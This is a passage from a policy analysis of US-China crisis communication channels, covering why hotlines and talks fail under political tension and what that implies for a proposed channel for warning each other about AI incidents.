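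Critics can use the model to argue against a voluntary channel. If governments report when disclosure does them little harm or discovery is likely, the channel will mostly carry reports of minor incidents and of incidents the receiver was about to find anyway. Serious incidents that nobody else can see will stay secret. The receiver also cannot be reassured by silence, because it may mean that nothing has happened or that the sender has decided not to report an incident.

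Elmgren and Koh still favour a voluntary channel, and their case is strongest where the other side will see an event but may misread it. For example, Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch could have prevented the Russian alert, even though Moscow could not verify the notice beforehand. A partial warning about an AI agent could likewise prevent a misreading by naming the source before the victim settles on the wrong one.

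Elmgren and Koh also acknowledge American worries that China would demand concessions for taking part. They think the best protection against this is for both governments to see roughly equal risks, so that neither feels it is doing the other a favour. That is also the condition under which *R* is worth something to both.

| Incident | Will the other side find out? | Value of a voluntary, partial warning |
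|---|---|---|
| Autonomous military vehicle loses contact near foreign forces | Almost certainly | High, if it comes early enough to be believable |
| Runaway agents in foreign servers | Often, but perhaps not whose they are | High: it names the source and tells victims where to look |
| Stolen model weights | Perhaps only once the thief uses them | High if it comes, but the owner has strong reasons to delay |
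| Near miss inside a laboratory | Almost never | Low, because few governments would send it |
| Failure of a secret weapon on home territory | Rarely | Low, because disclosure costs too much |

The objection is strongest for the last two rows and partly right about stolen weights. A binding duty to report would help with the theft, because silence would then also break a treaty and bring more blame. With the invented numbers, doubling *C* to 20 halves the threshold to 0.2. The duty would do very little about the near miss, since a government that expects never to be caught has no reason to fear a larger penalty.

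## Why channels stop working under political tension

A government may decide that honesty is in its interest and still fail to deliver a warning, because the other side has closed the channel or won't answer. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, and China refused. American officials had understood that the line was for such events. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes similar failures going back to 1999.

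### Four kinds of failure

A *formal suspension* is public and has a date, so the other side at least knows to look for another route. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight steps that China announced on 5 August 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, left Taiwan. China cancelled three sets of military talks, including the maritime meetings, and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants.

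With an *unanswered call*, the line still officially exists, but the caller can't tell whether the other side is refusing to answer or only delayed. China never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link in 2022 or 2023, but Elmgren and Koh argue that cancelling related talks made it unusable in practice. In 2016, a Chinese ship that had seized an American underwater drone acknowledged radio messages asking for its return, then ignored them.

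Some channels lapse. Stokes and Cooper's *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms* (2020) reports that a dialogue between the American and Chinese joint staffs, agreed in 2017, met only once. China cancelled the next session over American sanctions on its military's equipment department, and the dialogue never recovered. It is unclear whether a hotline between the presidents' special representatives, announced in 2013, ever came into service. Haenle's *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (2021) reports that the first Trump administration abandoned a high-level diplomatic and security dialogue in 2019, and that military exchanges fell from 41 in 2014 to fewer than 20 a year under Trump. International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* found that the two countries' defence ministries had no leader-level contact from August 2020 to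 April 2022.

The last kind is hard to see from outside, because the meetings go on without substance. A commentary in the South China Morning Post describes a "Catch-22" that lasted more than two decades, in which American officers wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft could avoid dangerous encounters, while Chinese officers objected to the encounters themselves. In *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* (Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow), Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University writes that presentations at the maritime talks tended to dwell on the other side's wrongdoing. The Diplomat's *Why China's Military Needs a New Communication Playbook* (2025) compares talking to Chinese officers with calling an automated customer service line. The equivalent in an AI channel would be a state that replies promptly to every notification, but only to complain about chip controls.

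Even empty meetings have some value. Freeman and McFarland recall that American and Chinese diplomats met regularly from the 1950s until 1971, while neither government recognised the other. The talks may have been little more than "structured shouting matches", but historians credit them with lowering the risk of war at several points.

### Seven shocks

| Shock | Channel | What happened | How long it lasted |
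|---|---|---|---|
| US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | Presidential hotline; military contacts | President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call; China suspended military contacts | About a week for the call; about eight months for defence talks |
| Collision near Hainan, April 2001 | US ambassador's calls; military contacts | China's foreign ministry did not respond at first; Washington later cut back military contacts | 12 hours for a reply; 11 days until China freed the crew; about 20 months for regular defence talks |
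| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Three military dialogues and five kinds of civilian cooperation | China cancelled or suspended all eight | About three months for climate talks; 17 for defence policy talks; 20 for maritime talks |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Defense Telephone Link | China refused Austin's call | About 14 months until the defence ministers held a substantive conversation |
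| US arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | Nuclear arms control talks | China declined to arrange another round | No further round in 2024 or 2025 |
| War in Ukraine, February 2023 | New START inspections, data and commission | Russia suspended its participation; the US then withheld its own data | Almost three years, until the treaty expired |
| Attack on tourists in Kashmir, April 2025 | Indus Waters Treaty | India suspended its participation | Open-ended: India demands that Pakistan first end its support for terrorism |

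After the shocks of 1999 and 2001, governments took between 12 hours and about a week to make first contact, and months or years to restore regular meetings. Both delays would hamper an AI channel, but the shorter one could do more immediate damage. The Hugging Face break-in was over in a weekend, so if a warning had gone unanswered for a week, the attack would have ended before the reply came.

In 1999 and 2001, the leaders or their close advisers eventually settled matters themselves. The South China Morning Post's *Unanswered phones, missed signals* quotes Amanda Hsiao of the International Crisis Group, who thought a collision like the one near Hainan in 2001 would now take "much more than 11 days to resolve".

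China does sometimes answer. In 2009, direct talks with the Chinese military helped end the harassment of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, according to Haenle, who was then on the National Security Council staff. He adds that such successes rarely make the news, so the record probably looks worse than it is. In the autumn of 2020, when Beijing feared an American attack, it took a call from the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs, who offered reassurance. Freeman and McFarland report that unofficial contacts between experts had helped by passing China's fears to the Pentagon.

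The 2020 call may have succeeded because China thought military action might be imminent. In 1999 the caller also wanted to reassure China, but only after people had already died, and an early conversation would have weakened China's protest. If the same pattern holds for AI, Beijing would be more likely to accept a message that agents are still inside a port's servers than an explanation of why they shut down a hospital last week. But the explanation is the message meant to stop a state from mistaking an accident for an attack.

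### Why governments suspend talks and ignore calls

Suspending talks is an easy way for a government to protest. It does not reduce trade or put soldiers at risk, it gets press coverage, and the government can end it whenever it likes. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman called the cancellations of 2022 a "necessary warning", according to China Daily. The suspension does harm only if an emergency comes later, so officials who are angry today can easily ignore that risk.

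Other governments protest in the same way. Washington reduced military contacts with China after the Hainan collision. In 2014, in protest over Crimea, it suspended a joint commission with Russia, including the working group responsible for the 2013 cyber links. After the balloon appeared, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing by four months. In each case, Washington gave up a chance to talk when it had the most to discuss.

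Governments also tend to cut off talks related to the dispute. When the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged military ties in 2014, China suspended a joint working group on cybersecurity. The joint staff dialogue ended because of sanctions on the Chinese military. On this evidence, disputes about AI would pose the greatest threat to an AI channel.

Calls also go unanswered because officials fear being blamed. Freeman and McFarland write that information in the Chinese system mostly flows downwards, and that a junior official who deals directly with a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence. So nobody wants to respond until the top leaders have settled on a position, which can take days. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Christian Science Monitor (*US-China conundrum*) that in China's military system "the impulse is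 to not be blamed". Haenle adds that the people at either end of a line often lack the authority to negotiate.

This explains the 12 hours of silence in 2001 better than the refusal in 2023. China's defence ministry gave a political reason for the refusal: the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Freeman and McFarland like Christian Ruhl's idea of a text line, on which a junior officer could confirm receipt without replying. That would help an officer who is waiting for instructions, but it would help less with a government that has decided not to talk. Even if nobody replies, though, a written warning delivers the server addresses it contains.

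A third cause is linkage, in which a state makes its use of a channel depend on an unrelated dispute. In July 2024 China halted nuclear arms talks with the United States. Its foreign ministry said American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the talks, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The ministry's spokesman offered to resume if Washington respected China's "core interests". *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists arms packages from December 2023 to June 2024 that add up to a little over $1 billion. The US State Department replied that China's decision "undermines strategic stability". A year earlier, mainland analysts had given a similar reason for refusing military talks, Minnie Chan reported in the South China Morning Post.

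A government can bargain in this way only if it thinks the other side wants the channel more. China has reason to think the United States does. The Stimson Center points out that American and Soviet forces met all over the world, whereas most of the worrying encounters between American and Chinese forces happen close to China or to areas it claims. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, quoted by Freeman and McFarland, says that China puts its ability to retaliate, and the secrecy that protects that ability, ahead of reassurance and risk reduction.

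### The argument that crisis lines encourage risk

Some Chinese officials and analysts object to crisis lines in principle because they think the lines make risky American conduct safer for the United States. In 2021 Tan Kefei, a defence ministry spokesman, said Washington shouldn't claim to want a hotline "while it keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific". Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, wrote in an essay quoted by Asia Times that the Americans want China to "ensure their so-called 'security' when they challenge China". A military commentator in the Global Times article *Bottom line must be respected despite of hotlines* (2021) argued that "hotlines cannot prevent the US from deliberately preparing for military conflicts".

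Freeman and McFarland sum up this view as "seatbelts for speeders". It rests on the idea that a crisis can be useful. Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University, in a text that Hsiao and colleagues discuss, writes that "crisis escalation is often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict". Another scholar, Zhang Tuosheng, describes defending China's interests short of war as "fighting without breaking". Both men regard China's missile tests near Taiwan in 1995–96 as a success. If danger makes an opponent back down, a channel that reduces the danger also removes some of the pressure to do so.

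Some sceptics still favour communication. The Global Times commentator ends by calling for a "practical and effective" mechanism that both militaries can keep to. Zhang has long wanted more dialogue, and Zhou argued in 2020 that the two countries would need more rules on AI, according to CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*.

The argument that hotlines encourage risk-taking, which Stokes and Cooper, two American analysts, trace to Thomas Schelling's work on deterrence, is valid but incomplete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a navy is considering ten patrols, which it values at 1 to 10 units, and that each has an expected harm of 8. It sails the two that are worth more than 8, for a total expected harm of 16. If a hotline cuts the harm per patrol to 5, the navy sails five patrols and the total rises to 25. If a better hotline cuts the harm to 1, the navy sails nine patrols,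 but the total falls to 9. A hotline can therefore increase or reduce the danger, depending on how much it reduces the harm from each patrol and how many more patrols it encourages.

American behaviour doesn't seem to have changed much while the maritime talks were suspended between August 2022 and April 2024. The US Navy kept sailing through the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, which suggests that Washington doesn't base its patrols on whether it can talk to Beijing about them. Stokes and Cooper also argue that Chinese leaders may take more risks against weaker neighbours if they are confident that the United States won't escalate.

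A Chinese official could make the same objection to an AI channel. The agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases belonged to an American company, and a channel might look like a way for American laboratories to keep running poorly controlled agents and apologise afterwards. But a laboratory deciding how closely to monitor its agents probably thinks about lawsuits and customers, and hardly at all about a channel between governments. The channel also gives the owner of the compromised server a warning it would not otherwise have had.

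### Channels that kept working

The American and Soviet navies kept up their annual reviews of incidents at sea through the worst tensions of the 1980s. In the autumn of 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles, and the Soviet Union refused to set a date for resuming talks on long-range weapons. The navies still met in 1984. Writing in 1985, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones partly credited the lack of publicity and the decision to leave the work to naval officers.

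When President Vladimir Putin suspended New START in 2023, he complained that the West wanted to inspect bomber bases that it was helping Ukraine to attack. Russia stopped sending the treaty's data, but Russia and the United States kept warning each other before launching long-range missiles, as a separate 1988 agreement requires. In November 2024, Russia also warned the United States about half an hour before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, though the Kremlin said it had not been obliged to.

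India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every 1 January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. They did so in 2026, less than eight months after four days of air and missile strikes on each other. Their directors of military operations had used their own hotline to arrange the end of that fighting.

When rivers rose in August 2025, India warned Pakistan of the danger of floods through its diplomats in Islamabad instead of the suspended Indus commission. The warning arrived, but for an AI incident, an embassy would be slower than a direct line to the people who run computer networks.

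### Testing the explanations

People who design channels often recommend a narrow scope, a low profile, routine use, a need both sides share, and civilian hosts. The table compares eight arrangements on these points, using ratings that are rough judgements.

| Arrangement and year | Narrow scope | Low profile | Routine use | Shared need | Host | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China maritime talks, 2022 | Yes | Fairly | Yes | Uneven | Military | Suspended |
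| Defense Telephone Link, 2023 | No | Fairly | No | Uneven | Military | Call refused |
| US–China climate talks, 2022 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Civilian | Suspended |
| New START inspections and data, 2023 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Suspended |
| Permanent Indus Commission, 2025 | Yes | Fairly | Yes | Uneven | Civilian | Suspended |
| Incidents at Sea reviews, 1980s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Military | Continued |
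| US–Russian launch notifications, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Continued |
| India–Pakistan nuclear lists, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Civilian | Continued |

*Civilian hosting* does worst in this comparison. Five of the eight forms of contact China stopped in August 2022 were civilian. Civilian hosts may still help a channel recover, since the climate talks resumed more than a year before the military ones. But counternarcotics cooperation took about as long to restart as the defence policy talks, so this pattern is weak.

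The channels that survived were all narrow in scope and routinely used, but so were the maritime talks and the Indus commission, which still stopped working. Routine use may matter more for telephone lines. According to Stokes and Cooper, the US and Chinese militaries used the Defense Telephone Link only four times from its creation in 2008 to 2014, so any call during a crisis was unusual and needed a decision from senior officials.

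A low profile fits better, because ending a channel works as a protest only if people notice, and few would notice the end of an obscure data exchange. But this protection is limited. Hardly anyone outside the two militaries followed the maritime talks until China put them third on a published list.

*Shared need* distinguishes fairly well between the channels that lasted and those that stopped. If launch notifications stopped, both Russia and the United States would face a greater risk of a false nuclear alarm. India, by contrast, is upstream of Pakistan and needs the river data less. This argument risks being circular, because it is easy to infer that both sides needed a channel from the fact that they kept it. New START also fits the pattern poorly, because Russia and the United States both gained from inspections and Russia gave them up anyway.

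Comparing channels within a single relationship is most useful because it holds the state of relations roughly constant. Russia suspended New START but kept notifying the United States of missile launches. India suspended its water treaty with Pakistan but kept exchanging lists of nuclear facilities. In both cases, the channel that continued had its own small agreement, so the government could protest by suspending the better-known treaty without affecting that channel.

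Eight cases are too few to establish why some channels keep working under political tension. The three channels that survived share four of the five features, so there is no way to tell which feature kept them working, and they were included because they survived. None of them is between the United States and China, possibly because of something about Chinese decision-making or the dispute over Taiwan that no channel design can fix.

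China has also been much more willing to negotiate channels than to use them in a crisis. Freeman and McFarland find that it often agreed to new ones after a crisis had passed, as with the presidential line of 1998, which followed the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1995–96. They conclude that Beijing values such negotiations as a way to repair relations. The agreement of September 2026 was reached during a period of warmer relations, so it is little guide to whether anyone will answer when relations are tense.

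### Chips, tariffs and military talks in late 2026

The first strains came within two months. On 16 November the US Commerce Department filed a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), American chips now need a licence if a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The rule also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Beijing called the restrictions "economic coercion", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

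The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Naval officers from both countries were in Shanghai that day for the second of three days of maritime talks. They reviewed the year's encounters and discussed topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Earlier that month, defence officials had spent two days in Washington discussing crisis communications. In September, the commander of China's forces facing Taiwan met the head of US Indo-Pacific Command in Canada, ending a two-year freeze in talks at that level, according to The Korea Times.

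Relations worsened after the Shenzhen meeting. The United States announced new tariffs of 20 per cent on Chinese goods. The rate could double if trade talks collapse. On 30 November, three government bodies warned American companies of a "significant deterioration" in China's business environment, Eric Martin of Bloomberg reported. The same day, China announced plans to restrict exports of humanoid robots. On 1 December, its Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "malicious smearing".

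The military talks show at most that the maritime talks survived the chip rule, since the Washington meeting came two weeks before that rule and the Shanghai round came before the tariffs and the advisory. The maritime talks had survived trade disputes before. The two sides held a maritime working group in April 2025, the same week that Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The shocks that stopped Chinese military talks in the past concerned Taiwan, deaths, or sanctions on the military itself, so an arms sale to Taiwan would be a harder test than a tariff.

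There are also signs of less visible kinds of failure. The memorandum on crisis communication and prevention that the two militaries promised in September has moved slowly, partly because of disagreements within the American administration, according to The Korea Times. In June, days after a maritime meeting in Hawaii, China Daily published *To show its sincerity for talks, US should rein in its allies* (2026), whose headline set a condition that naval officers have no power to meet. The Chinese military says the Shanghai talks were meant to carry out the "important consensus" between the two presidents. If the presidents fall out, it could cite the loss of that consensus as a reason to stop talking.

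An AI channel would be more exposed to this friction than the maritime talks are, because Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He run the AI dialogue within the trade consultations. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the chip rule. Bessent's own department therefore helped produce the measure most likely to anger the officials he is supposed to arrange incident warnings with. China's Commerce Ministry, which speaks for the trade consultations, also issued the reply to the business advisory.

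The AI dialogue's connection with trade may protect it for now. Both governments want the truce in their trade war to last, and cancelling the dialogue could endanger it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders still spoke of stable relations in Shenzhen and expected to meet again in Miami in December. But the truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI dialogue could end along with the trade talks, even if neither government has any complaint about AI. Each side would have less reason to cancel a short, separate agreement on incident warnings, run by duty officers who have no part in tariffs or chips.
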